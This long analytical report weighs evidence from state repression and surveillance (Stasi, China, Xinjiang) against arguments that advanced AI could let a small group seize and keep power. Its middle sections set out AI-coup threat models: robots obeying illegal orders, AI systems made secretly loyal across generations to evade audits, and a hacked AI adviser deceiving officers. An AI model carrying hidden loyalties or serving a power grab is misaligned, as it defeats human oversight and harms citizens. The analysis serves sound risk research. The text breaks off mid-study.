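# Digital repression by states as evidence about AI-enabled concentration of power

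## How autocrats stay in power and why they depend on other people

An autocracy is a state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Its ruler may command tens of millions of people, though he will never meet nearly all of them and any handful could overpower him if they were alone with him. Political thinkers have long asked why people obey him anyway. The usual answer is that many other people help him, and much of the research on autocracy is about how a ruler wins these helpers, watches them and sometimes loses them.

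The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), found it surprising how easily the few govern the many. He argued that the governed have force on their side, so rulers can rely only on "opinion", by which he meant the belief that a government serves the general interest and beliefs about who has a right to power and to property. Hume thought that even a tyrant who rules by fear depends on opinion. A tyrant's own physical strength doesn't reach far, so most people fear him because they expect others to carry out his orders, and those others need some reason to do it. Hume wrote that a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his praetorian guard, the soldiers who protected him, "like men, by their opinion".

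People obey an autocrat partly because of what they guess others will do. Someone who detests the ruler will still obey if they think everyone else will. The argument that autocrats depend on other people also assumes that armed forces are made up of people, who can change their minds.

### Threats from the population and from insiders

Political scientists still draw Hume's distinction between the harmless subjects and the armed guard. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) argues that two conflicts shape every dictatorship. The ruler is in conflict with the population he excludes from power and also with the people he shares power with. This report calls the second group insiders, meaning the officers, officials, party figures and technicians whose cooperation he needs and who can betray him.

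Insiders removed most of the dictators who were forced from office between 1946 and 2008. Svolik identified all 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office in that period other than by natural death or a constitutional procedure such as an election or a hereditary succession. The manner of the fall was clear for 303 of them. Insiders removed 205, about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. Insiders still lead by a wide margin if one excludes leaders who lasted less than a year, who might have fallen simply because they were new.

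Svolik attributes this betrayal to the lack of a court or other independent authority that can hold a dictator to a bargain with his allies. When he promises them a share of power, their only protection is the threat to overthrow him. He has a strong incentive to test that threat by taking a little more than his share. The allies can't be sure that a rebellion would succeed, so they may let a small encroachment pass. Regular meetings of a politburo or ruling council help because they let the allies see what the dictator is doing, which makes a misunderstanding less likely to end in a coup.

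Sometimes the encroachments succeed one after another until the allies can no longer threaten the ruler. Svolik calls such rulers established autocrats, and expects them to be rare but to keep appearing. Stalin was one, and died of a stroke. Two others, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi, were overthrown by a foreign army and an uprising respectively. So rulers vary in how exposed they are to their insiders, and a few escaped most of that threat with almost no modern technology. They still needed people to work for them, but they had removed those people's ability to act together against them.

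Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, extended Svolik's data to 2012 and found that the share of autocrats who left office through mass protests, strikes or riots had tripled after the Cold War, from 4 to 12 percent. In 2010–12, the years of the Arab uprisings, it reached a quarter. Coups fell from about half of all exits in the 1960s and 1970s to less than a tenth in the decade before 2012. These percentages are not comparable with Svolik's, because they include rulers who died in office or left by constitutional means, and because "coup" here means a seizure of power by the military, where Svolik counts removal by any insider. Part of the decline in coups came from a decline in military regimes, where coups are the normal way to change leaders. These regimes shrank from 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 to under 10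 percent. In a longer essay the same year, *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, the two researchers still judged revolt a smaller threat than removal by insiders, once removals that elites decide behind closed doors are counted along with coups.

The trend may not have lasted, either. In *Only a Moment in Time?*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) studied mass mobilisation from 1900 to 2019 with statistical models that let its effect change from year to year. For most of the twentieth century, rulers who faced mass mobilisation were more likely to lose office. After 2010, the researchers could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. They also cite Erica Chenoweth's count of nonviolent campaigns, in which the success rate dropped from over 65 percent in the 1990s to 34 percent after 2010. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz measured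 the share of fallen rulers who fell to protest, which can rise because protests become more common, even while each one achieves less. Still, a conclusion in 2012 that mass protest was becoming the main danger to autocrats would have relied heavily on a few unusual years.

Assigning each autocrat's fall to a single cause also hides how threats combine. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, report that only 7 percent of the autocrats who fell between 1950 and 2012 did so because of nonviolent mass protest, while a third fell to coups. But they warn that the categories overlap. Erich Honecker cited poor health when he resigned as leader of East Germany in October 1989, but his colleagues had pushed him out because they feared that his hard line against the growing protests would bring them all down. Researchers could reasonably classify his fall as removal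 by insiders, a result of protest or voluntary retirement.

A ruler can fall without the regime ending. Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and the Soviet system continued. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy followed only about 20 percent of autocrats' exits. It followed 45 percent of exits through revolt and 10 percent of exits through coups. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig 2018) examines more than 1,900 regimes since 1789 and finds that they most commonly ended through coups or transformations guided by the incumbents. Entrenchment means a rise in the time a ruler or regime can expect to stay in power, or in the difficulty of removing it. A regime can therefore become entrenched even when its individual leaders are not safe.

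### Repression, co-optation and legitimation

Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, sorts a ruler's responses to these threats into repression, co-optation and legitimation. In a later book, *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, he matches repression to threats from the organised opposition, co-optation to threats from the elite, and legitimation to threats from ordinary citizens.

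Repression is the use or threat of physical sanctions to punish people for some activity and deter others from it. North Korea, which built a dense network of prison camps within a few years at the end of the 1950s, is an extreme case. Gerschewski also counts quieter measures as repression, such as surveillance, harassment and the denial of jobs or university places. He doubts that any regime can survive for long on repression alone, because it costs too much.

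Co-optation means giving people who could harm the ruler money, office or a share in decisions, so that their fortunes depend on the ruler's. Burma's military government gave each senior officer a separate domain of operation. This provided every officer with enough to stay loyal while preventing any from becoming too powerful. The generals also kept files of incriminating evidence on their colleagues.

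Legitimation is the process of winning support, or at least toleration. In Mexico, the Institutional Revolutionary Party won votes for decades partly because voters associated it with economic growth. It lost the presidency in 2000, after a generation had grown up without that growth. Gerschewski calls this specific support, which people give in return for results. Diffuse support attaches to what a regime stands for, such as a religion, a nation or an ideology, and can outlast poor results. He acknowledges that the evidence for legitimation is mostly anecdotal, because survey answers in an autocracy are hard to trust and a lack of protest may only mean that people are afraid.

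Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* that leaders loosen their rule when they mainly fear the masses and tighten it when they mainly fear the elite. A leader who fears both has no obvious choice, because reducing one danger can increase the other.

### The loyalty-competence trade-off

Before co-opting anyone, a ruler must choose whom to keep close, and the most able subordinates are also the most dangerous. A general who can plan a campaign against rebels can also plan a coup, and a minister who can run the economy can build a following. Rulers therefore face a loyalty-competence trade-off, and they tend to promote loyal mediocrities and accept worse work.

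How much a ruler loses by choosing loyalty over professionalism depends on what the ruler needs done. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that some scholars credit the relatively professional armies of Egypt and Tunisia with resisting calls for a brutal crackdown in 2011. Syria's security services, which recruited largely by clan, rushed to defend the regime. Loyalty was more useful than professionalism for surviving that year, but an invasion or an economic crisis would have tested other qualities.

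The ruler must also find out who is loyal and who is competent, and both are hard to judge. Gerschewski mentions that autocrats hold elections partly because the results show which local officials can deliver votes in their districts.

### The information problem

Frightened people do not tell a ruler what they think of him. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his book on the political economy of dictatorship, illustrates this with the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every available prize for it, guests begged him to sing after dinner, and Nero concluded that the Greeks were the only people who really listened to music. He could not have obtained a sincere opinion through rewards or threats, because either would have given people a reason to flatter him. Wintrobe concluded from this information problem that the more power dictators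 have over their subjects, the less they know about them and the more reason they have to feel insecure.

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) called it preference falsification when people hide their dislike of the government for as long as the opposition looks weak. Each person has a threshold, the number of open opponents it would take for them to join in. A small change in one person's threshold can make the difference between calm and revolution, as an invented example with ten people shows. One will protest alone, two will join once two others are protesting, and the other seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine protesters. The first person goes out, nobody follows, and the country looks calm. Now suppose one of the two who were waiting for two protesters becomes slightly bolder and needs only one. That person joins the first, the other who was waiting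 for two joins them, and each new protester brings out the next until all ten are protesting.

Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applied the theory to the Eastern European revolutions of 1989, which surprised participants as well as leaders. People had hidden their feelings, which made governments they despised seem invincible. Kuran predicted that revolutions would keep surprising the world. By his reasoning, a ruler who hopes to foresee one must know more than how many people dislike the government. The ruler must also know how many others would have to protest before each of them joined, and they may not know that themselves.

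But concealment protects rulers too, and this weakens Wintrobe's conclusion. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, built a formal model in which the ruler and the opposition are equally in the dark. Both begin with a probability *p* that the ruler is popular. A popular ruler always receives public displays of support. An unpopular one receives them with probability *q*, which is higher in a more repressive state because more people pretend. After seeing a cheering crowd, both sides therefore put the chance that the ruler is really popular at

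*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

The ruler then decides whether to mobilise the security forces. Mobilising always defeats a challenge, and its downside for the ruler is smaller the more repressive the state already is. The opposition decides whether to challenge, which also has a downside, and it wins only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilised.

Suppose *p* is 0.4 and a challenge would set the opposition back by 0.4 of what power is worth to it. In a mild regime, where *q* is 0.1, a cheering crowd raises the estimate of the ruler's popularity to 0.87. The opposition sees a 13 percent chance of winning and doesn't challenge him. In a harsh regime, where *q* is 0.8, the same crowd raises the estimate only to about 0.45. The opposition now sees about a 55 percent chance of winning, so a challenge looks worthwhile unless the ruler mobilises. He can spend resources on a mobilisation that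 may be unnecessary, or take the risk that the applause is insincere.

What the ruler does depends on how easily he can mobilise people to show support. The most repressive rulers mobilise them and, in the model, always survive, so Wintrobe's claim that more power means less security fails for them. Moderately repressive rulers who were unlikely to be popular to begin with are in more danger. They risk calling on a crowd that won't support them, and sometimes it doesn't. Gehlbach and colleagues think this happened to Nicolae Ceaușescu when he called a rally in Bucharest in December 1989 and the crowd jeered. Elections that allow some real competition can help such a ruler. If a win is a credible enough sign of popularity, it discourages challengers even when fraud produced it.

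All of this holds only if the forces obey the ruler's orders, and soldiers have sometimes refused. The model also leaves out insiders, who brought down rulers more often in Svolik's data.

### From liberation technology to digital repression

Around 2011, when protesters in several Arab countries used social media to organise and to publicise abuses, people often called the internet and mobile phones "liberation technology". This hope fits Kuran's theory that when people can easily show their discontent, others learn that they are not alone. In 2014, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz expected that social media would probably continue to make revolts easier, but noted that dictators could also use it to track opponents. Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues (2023), in *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, describe how the "initial euphoria" gave way to research on what autocrats themselves do with digital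 tools, including whether those tools help regimes last. They group the tools by whether rulers use them to learn what subjects think and plan, to influence what they do, or to shape what they believe. Digital repression is the common name for using surveillance, censorship, shutdowns, online propaganda and related tools to keep political control. The term is broader than repression in Gerschewski's sense because it includes propaganda, which he would class as legitimation. Most of this research concerns the control of ordinary citizens. Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, call that a significant gap, given how many autocrats fall to their own insiders.

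## The argument that advanced AI could let a small group take and keep power

The concentration-of-power threat model is the argument that advanced AI could give one person or a small group power that nobody else can check or take back. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds top human experts at governing, policing, fighting and persuading. The argument starts from the possibility that machines could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, in which case a mutiny or a mass resignation might no longer endanger an autocrat.

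*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It describes how a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company could seize a country, even an established democracy, by using AI systems to do work that would otherwise need many human supporters. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers the subject more broadly. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries most about a state that is already autocratic.

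### Six premises

These writers arrange the argument differently, but between them they rely on six premises:

1. Anyone who wants to take or keep power needs the cooperation of many people, and their ability to refuse limits what that person can do.
2. Advanced AI will be able to do these people's work.
3. Governments and armies will hand over enough of the work that human refusals no longer matter.
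4. The AI systems will obey one person or a small group, even against the law.
5. The people who might resist will not have AI of comparable power.
6. A group that gains power in this way will be able to keep it.

The case for premise 1 is historical. Davidson and colleagues cite Svolik's work on dictators, the many soldiers who have refused to join coups, and the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when senior American justice officials resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. But they mention that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The plotters in such cases needed the rest of the army only to stay out of the way. This makes a takeover using AI easier to imagine, since a plotter would not have to automate a whole army. It also means that the need for human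 help was never much of an obstacle in some countries.

Davidson and colleagues support premise 2 with a calculation based on a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough chips for about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates of the computation in a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI systems used computing power as efficiently as brains do, the company could run between 10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁶ (a million) and 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10¹⁰ (ten billion) AI workers. The top of that range is ten thousand times the bottom, and the calculation assumes the human-level skill that the premise is about. It shows only that if such AI exists, it will probably be plentiful. Arresting people and guarding buildings would also take robots. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once factories make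 them in large numbers, but they acknowledge that robots still need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

Davidson and colleagues expect military rivalry to push armies to adopt very capable AI, especially in a war or a crisis, when officials have less time for checks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar responded to the objection that armies buy new technology very slowly by noting that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years. She added that a slow pace worries her more than a moderate one, because an army with little practice in vetting AI might suddenly adopt a lot of it. Her concern is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how likely sudden adoption is.

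### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues use three risk factors to defend premises 4 and 5. Two concern the loyalty of AI systems, which here means only that a system reliably acts in someone's interest.

An AI workforce has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one leader instead of the law or an institution. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that replaces soldiers with robots while tensions with a rival are rising. The head of state, who lawfully commands the army, insists that the robots follow his orders. The developers train the robots to obey both him and the law, but nobody decides what they should do when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some situations.

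Davidson and colleagues expect public pressure for AI systems that respect the law, and do not think AI will be slavishly loyal by default. But in a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is. A robot that defers to the president can help him stage a coup. Armies may not want to buy a robot that judges for itself and sometimes refuses a commander who insists that his order is legal. A leader with better AI than everyone else could also search for legal arguments that the robots would accept, or feed them false information about recent events.

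AI developers can try to preserve the check that officials' refusals place on a ruler by training their systems to refuse as well. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, the company writes that illegitimate rulers have always needed "many hands" and that AI could make those hands unnecessary. It wants Claude to see itself as one of those hands and refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. If this training worked reliably, a ruler who replaced his officials with Claude could still be refused. But another developer could train its systems differently, and later management at Anthropic could rewrite the document. Whether premise 4 holds will therefore depend partly on who controls the training.

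A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company would be best placed to create one. Once AI systems do the company's research, he could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then do the same to the next, and an army could eventually buy systems that had passed every test but would still side with him in a coup.

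Researchers have already trained models to hide their goals, but Davidson and colleagues describe this deception as basic and easy to discover. In one experiment they cite, auditors who could inspect a model's training data found an objective that its makers had concealed, but a team that could only question the model did not. A company head with something to hide would therefore have a reason to restrict auditors' access. Better AI could also improve detection, and nobody yet knows whether hiding goals or finding them will be easier.

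The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people have far better AI for weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion than anyone else. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to force some developers out, and governments may merge the others into a single project for security reasons. Within a project, AI could replace the researchers who now need access to the best models, leaving only the leaders with access. A project's lead over its rivals could also grow quickly. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI can fully automate AI research. About three years separated the releases of GPT-2, an early language model that few people used, and ChatGPT.

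In one dataset, the models that were most expensive to train came from four groups between 2000 and 2020 and from more than twenty since then, which is a trend away from concentration. Davidson and colleagues report this figure, and add that latecomers may find it easy to catch up and that spies may steal models. They consider these points weaker than the reasons to expect concentration. They may be right, but their forecast then depends on the recent trend ending.

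The risk factors lead to several kinds of AI-enabled coup. A leader could order robots that are openly or secretly loyal to him to surround the government. Someone with superior hacking tools could disable part of an automated army and take over the rest. A company with robot factories could secretly build its own force. This route doesn't depend on premise 3, because it would work even if the state's army had automated nothing. AI could also assist an ordinary coup. In one hypothetical scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell all those officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

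### Concentration without a coup

In her profile, Hadshar allows that power could become concentrated without a coup. She calls concentration "extreme" only if a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future, so seizing one government would be only a step towards it. Power grabs could combine with economic change, as the owners of AI grow rich and citizens' labour loses its value. They could also combine with what she calls epistemic interference, which erodes people's ability to understand what is happening and to act together against it.

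Her main scenario is about a fictional company, Apex AI. In 2029 its systems learn to do AI research as well as people can, and the American government puts all AI development under a council on which Apex has three of the nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict collapse, and he gives up. By 2035 Apex and its merger partner control so much of what officials and the public read that their executives could take over openly but don't need to.

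Hadshar and Davidson both include power grabs and economic and epistemic factors in their accounts, but they disagree mildly about emphasis. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar said that the economic and epistemic factors matter more than Davidson expects. The disagreement affects what would count as a warning, because a coup happens at an identifiable time, whereas citizens in the Apex story could not tell from any single event that they had lost control.

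Hadshar also said that the outcome she fears would be far more extreme than anything in the past. If AI stopped improving at its present level, she would expect power to stay about as concentrated as it has been historically. The fact that no government has ever achieved such control therefore doesn't refute her prediction, though it leaves her without a precedent to support it. Past cases can only test the premises of her argument one at a time.

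Her profile also lists reasons why power might stay distributed. AI may turn out to be less capable than she assumes, or may speed up its own development only a little. Voters, courts and rival elites may defend themselves successfully. Would-be rulers may hesitate to use AI for a power grab if they can't be sure that it won't turn on them, as the guard could turn on Hume's emperor.

### Amodei on the limits of human cruelty

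Amodei claims that today's autocracies can be only so repressive because they need people to carry out orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they will be, while AI would not. He lists four uses of AI that could remove this limit on repression. Swarms of armed drones could follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could read all electronic communication and pick out people who disagree with the government, even those who never say so. AI companions that learn about a person over years could shape that person's opinions. An AI strategist, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", could advise the ruler on how to combine these tools.

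He fears the Chinese Communist Party most, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, followed by other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, implicitly including his own.

Amodei's limit is narrower than the one in premise 1 because he is thinking only of conscience. A guard may also desert because he expects the ruler to fall or because a rival has promised him more. AI could remove these reasons too, so a ruler might gain a lot from it even if his police had no scruples. People sometimes have very few. Hadshar mentions in her profile that the Khmer Rouge used human labour to murder a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Replacing security forces with AI could make repression much worse where conscience restrains them, but elsewhere the ruler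 may gain more from using AI to gather information or protect himself against betrayal.

Amodei made a more modest version of the claim in June 2026, when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that professionally trained people are more likely to refuse. This version is easier to compare with history, because researchers can count how often soldiers refused such orders and look at the circumstances.

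In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Rory Truex put that question to Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, two scholars of Chinese censorship and propaganda. Pan doubted that any new technology is bound to favour governments or citizens, and cited the disappointed hopes for social media. Roberts granted that AI might let a government watch people without relying on human agents whose interests differ from its own, but she expected citizens to keep learning what the machines look for and changing their behaviour. Both were talking mainly about the control of information. Citizens who can fool a censor may still be unable to resist an automated army, so their doubts count more against Amodei's claims about surveillance and propaganda than against his claim about drones.

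Amodei replies that countermeasures will require AI about as powerful as the government's, which ordinary citizens of an autocracy won't have. The dispute depends largely on premise 5. If simple tricks or widely available AI are enough to evade the state, Roberts's game continues. Otherwise, it ends once the government is far enough ahead.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Writers on this subject often conflate the claims that AI helps incumbents repress, that it lets newcomers seize power, and that the result is permanent. Any of them could be true without the others. Amodei imagines a world split between several powers with advanced AI, each too strong for the others to conquer and each repressing its own people. In that world, AI helps incumbents repress without letting newcomers seize power. A newcomer could also seize power without keeping it. For example, a general who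 took over a country with hacked drones might lose it to a better hacker a month later.

The first two claims can even conflict, because AI could make repression more effective but leave the ruler less secure. A ruler who replaces his guards with AI no longer has to worry about their ambitions, but he becomes vulnerable to whoever built the systems and whoever can break into them.

The claim about repression has the most historical support. Amodei points out that China already uses AI-based surveillance, including against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. This is evidence that a government wants these tools and can use them to harm people, but not of how much longer the tools keep it in power. When he goes from current surveillance to a state without human limits, he is reasoning about future AI.

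Davidson and colleagues support the claim about newcomers with the record of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. They also describe elected leaders who dismantled the checks on their own power, as in Venezuela and Hungary. Such leaders are both incumbents and usurpers, which blurs the line between the first two claims. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that almost none of the coups happened in mature democracies. They attribute this to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions, and to each soldier's expectation that the others will be loyal too. They then argue that AI would remove this obstacle by removing the need for soldiers, but that step rests on a forecast about AI, not on the historical record.

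The claim that a small group could keep power permanently rests almost entirely on reasoning. Hadshar argues in her profile that strikes and uprisings would lose their force once machines did all the work and the fighting. She adds that AI could go on pursuing a dictator's aims after his death, and that a single world power would have no foreign enemies. Every past ruler has been mortal and has needed human help, so she has no precedent to cite, and the fall of past dictatorships does not prove her wrong.

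### Carrying findings from the past to advanced AI

A finding about past repression applies to advanced AI if the cause behind it would still operate once AI replaces the people involved. Judging this requires knowing what a tool achieved, which human input made it work or limited it, whether advanced AI changes that input, and who gains from the change.

The "50 cent army" are people, often government officials, who write posts on Chinese social media to distract readers from sensitive subjects. They succeeded, but the government needed many of them because each post took somebody's time. AI removes that limit, and in the interview with Truex, Roberts thought the work had probably already moved away from manual posting. But Pan pointed out that readers' attention is still limited. A finding that people ignored most of the posts might therefore still apply when AI writes them, although a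 finding that the state could not write enough posts would not.

It is less clear who gains from AI. Critics of the government can also use it to produce text for almost nothing, which could cancel out the government's advantage of having more staff. But if people get most of their information from a few AI models, whoever controls those models has the advantage. Roberts noted that China can block foreign models, and Pan noted that it already requires domestic models to censor their answers.

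The test can mislead when it relies on well-documented surveillance states, because they are a biased sample. East Germany became a standard example partly because it lasted four decades and left behind an enormous archive of police files. A regime that built up a secret police and collapsed within two years would have left fewer files and attracted fewer historians. Suppose that 100 rulers invest heavily in surveillance, 100 similar rulers do not, and 20 in each group stay in power for thirty years. Surveillance has made no difference to how many last, but someone who reads only about the 20 surveillance states that lasted could wrongly conclude that surveillance kept their rulers in power.

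The small coups that Davidson and colleagues cite have the same problem, because all of them succeeded. Ten soldiers were enough to carry out a coup in Ghana, but that does not show how often groups that small have failed or been arrested before they could act.

Selection bias can also make repression look weaker than it is, because journalists and scholars write about revolutions that surprised dictators but seldom about protests that nobody dared to organise. To measure the effect of a tool of repression, researchers have to compare rulers who had it with similar rulers who lacked it, including rulers who fell early and years when nothing seemed to happen.

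## What surveillance costs and whether it reduces protest

To stop a protest through surveillance, a state has to collect information, connect it to a particular person, judge whether that person is a threat and decide what to do. Then someone usually has to act, perhaps by calling the person's employer or knocking on their door. Rulers used to need people for all these steps. Cameras, phones and software now do much of the collecting and a growing part of the judging, so surveillance gives early evidence of what happens when machines replace some of a ruler's helpers but not all.

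### The Stasi

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, relied on people to carry out surveillance. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) estimates that in the 1980s it had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, or around 0.5 and 0.84 percent of the population, which together is about one in every 75 East Germans. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) describes the Stasi as the only exception to the rule that surveillance states were small before the digital age.

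Informers collected much of the Stasi's information. They kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours. A Stasi officer chose each informer, generally turned volunteers away, and met the informer regularly in secret. Officers in 209 county offices ran these networks under orders from their district offices. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) notes that the Stasi collected more data than its analysts could process.

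Acting on informers' reports took still more people, many of them outside the Stasi, such as university administrators and factory managers. The regime imprisoned some opponents, but it preferred quieter methods. Universities refused places to students whom the Stasi suspected, and employers denied people promotions or dismissed them. Officers also spread partly true rumours to ruin people's reputations.

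Lichter and colleagues studied the long-run effects of Stasi spying on East Germans by comparing counties along the borders between Stasi districts and following their residents through surveys after reunification in 1990. Almost everything in East Germany was under central control, but each Stasi district office decided for itself how to secure its territory, so the density of informers could jump at a district border even where the people on both sides were much alike. A simple comparison of heavily and lightly spied-on places would have been unreliable, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already distrustful or poor.

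People from more heavily spied-on counties trusted strangers less, took less interest in politics and earned less. A standard deviation measures how far values typically fall from their average. An increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, a little over a third of the average density, lowered trust by 0.1 standard deviations and monthly income by 84 euros, and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. Less education seems to explain much of the economic damage.

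Most of this harm appeared after the regime had fallen, so the regime didn't bear it. It does suggest that informers do damage that a secret police budget leaves out. The study was not designed to test whether informers prevented protest, and the regime's record is ambiguous. East Germany was relatively stable for a long time after 1961, but the Berlin Wall went up that year and could also explain the stability. The regime lost control in 1989 even though the density of informers had stayed roughly constant throughout the 1980s.

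### Pei's case for organised labour in China

China watches far more people than East Germany did, though its secret police is much smaller relative to its population. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei attributes Chinese control mainly to organised human labour rather than technology.

In a 2024 interview with The Diplomat about his book *The Sentinel State*, Pei estimates that China has about 2 million uniformed police and that the police bureau responsible for domestic security has perhaps 100,000 agents. A force as large relative to China's population as the Stasi was to East Germany's would have 8.4 million. Pei has also written that China's other secret service, the Ministry of State Security, plays a secondary role at home and concentrates on ethnic minorities and people with suspected foreign connections.

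The Communist Party makes up the difference by having universities, neighbourhood committees and state-owned companies watch people for it. Most informants receive no pay, according to an essay in China Leadership Monitor. Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that there may be as many as 15 million of them. That would be about 1 percent of the population, slightly more than the share of East Germans who informed for the Stasi.

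The comparison is rough because most Chinese informants do milder work. Only about 3 percent of the information they give officials concerns known targets, such as dissidents or members of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. The rest is about what is going on in society. The police also run their own spies. According to a police gazette that Pei found, about a tenth of these spies in Shaanxi province infiltrated criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, while 40 percent watched places such as railway stations and libraries. Pei based his estimates on local government yearbooks and a few such disclosures, so the national totals are uncertain.

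Pei also describes "grid management", which divides the country into grids of about 1,000 people. An attendant patrols each grid with a smartphone and reports anything from rubbish in the street to signs of unrest. One attendant per grid would mean about 1.4 million attendants nationwide. Local governments have to pay them, and officials find it hard to combine the attendants' reports.

Pei thinks the technology is easier to evade than the informants. A mask or a hat can confuse a face recognition camera, but nobody knows which colleague is reporting on them. His claim about masks and hats may already be out of date, since Xu cites systems that their makers say can recognise people behind hats, sunglasses and scarves. His point about money has held up better. Cameras need repairs, upgrades and, in a dusty country, constant cleaning, and local governments, which fund 85 percent of the domestic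 security budget, are short of cash. Pei still thinks technology makes the Chinese system more powerful than the Stasi. For example, the police in Shanghai can locate a traveller from Beijing as soon as the traveller turns on a phone.

Local officials can lack the resources for surveillance even online, where one would expect machines to do most of it. Zhang, Xu and Liu did fieldwork in a county office in eastern China that oversees the internet and found that it lacked technology, authority and staff. The office coped by outsourcing surveillance, organising people to report content en masse and borrowing employees from elsewhere.

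### Xinjiang's IJOP and the case for technology

Weber accepts that Pei is right about the past but thinks AI is now taking over desk work that human officers used to do. China has about 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two citizens, and police can use language models to search the footage for a person in a green hoodie or a car being driven oddly. AI also suggests where to send patrols and how many officers an incident needs. Weber expects machines to end up doing almost all of this work. He describes a system that the computer company Lenovo introduced in the cities of Yichang and Wuyishan in 2025, in which software carries out some decisions itself while humans set goals and approve important decisions.

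The most intensive use of such technology has been in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and official records to pick out people for investigation. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) calls Xinjiang the clearest case of digital control working as the government intended.

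Officials supplied much of the IJOP's data and visited residents to investigate what it flagged. Human Rights Watch examined the code of the system's mobile app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Officials used the app to enter details about residents, including their height, blood type and religious practice. When the platform flagged something unusual, such as a household that used too much electricity, it prompted an official to investigate. The official asked questions and chose an explanation from a list that included renovations and new appliances.

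According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for the internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. No team of analysts could have compared so many records in a week without computers. But somebody still had to find, detain and guard these people, and the regional government hired heavily to do it. Zenz and Leibold (2017), in *Chen Quanguo*, found that it had advertised tens of thousands of new security jobs in about a year.

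The evidence from Xinjiang therefore supports both sides. The platform made it possible to sort a whole population by suspicion, as Weber would emphasise, and the government then needed many more people, as Pei would expect. The case can't show how much the technology contributed to control, because the cameras, the camps and the new police arrived together.

### Whether face recognition reduces unrest

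In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure how AI surveillance affects protest. They studied face recognition across China's prefectures, the administrative level below the province, to test whether AI helps the government control unrest and whether the government's purchases in turn help the AI industry.

They measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world, which listed 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. To measure purchases, they matched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms. This yielded 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

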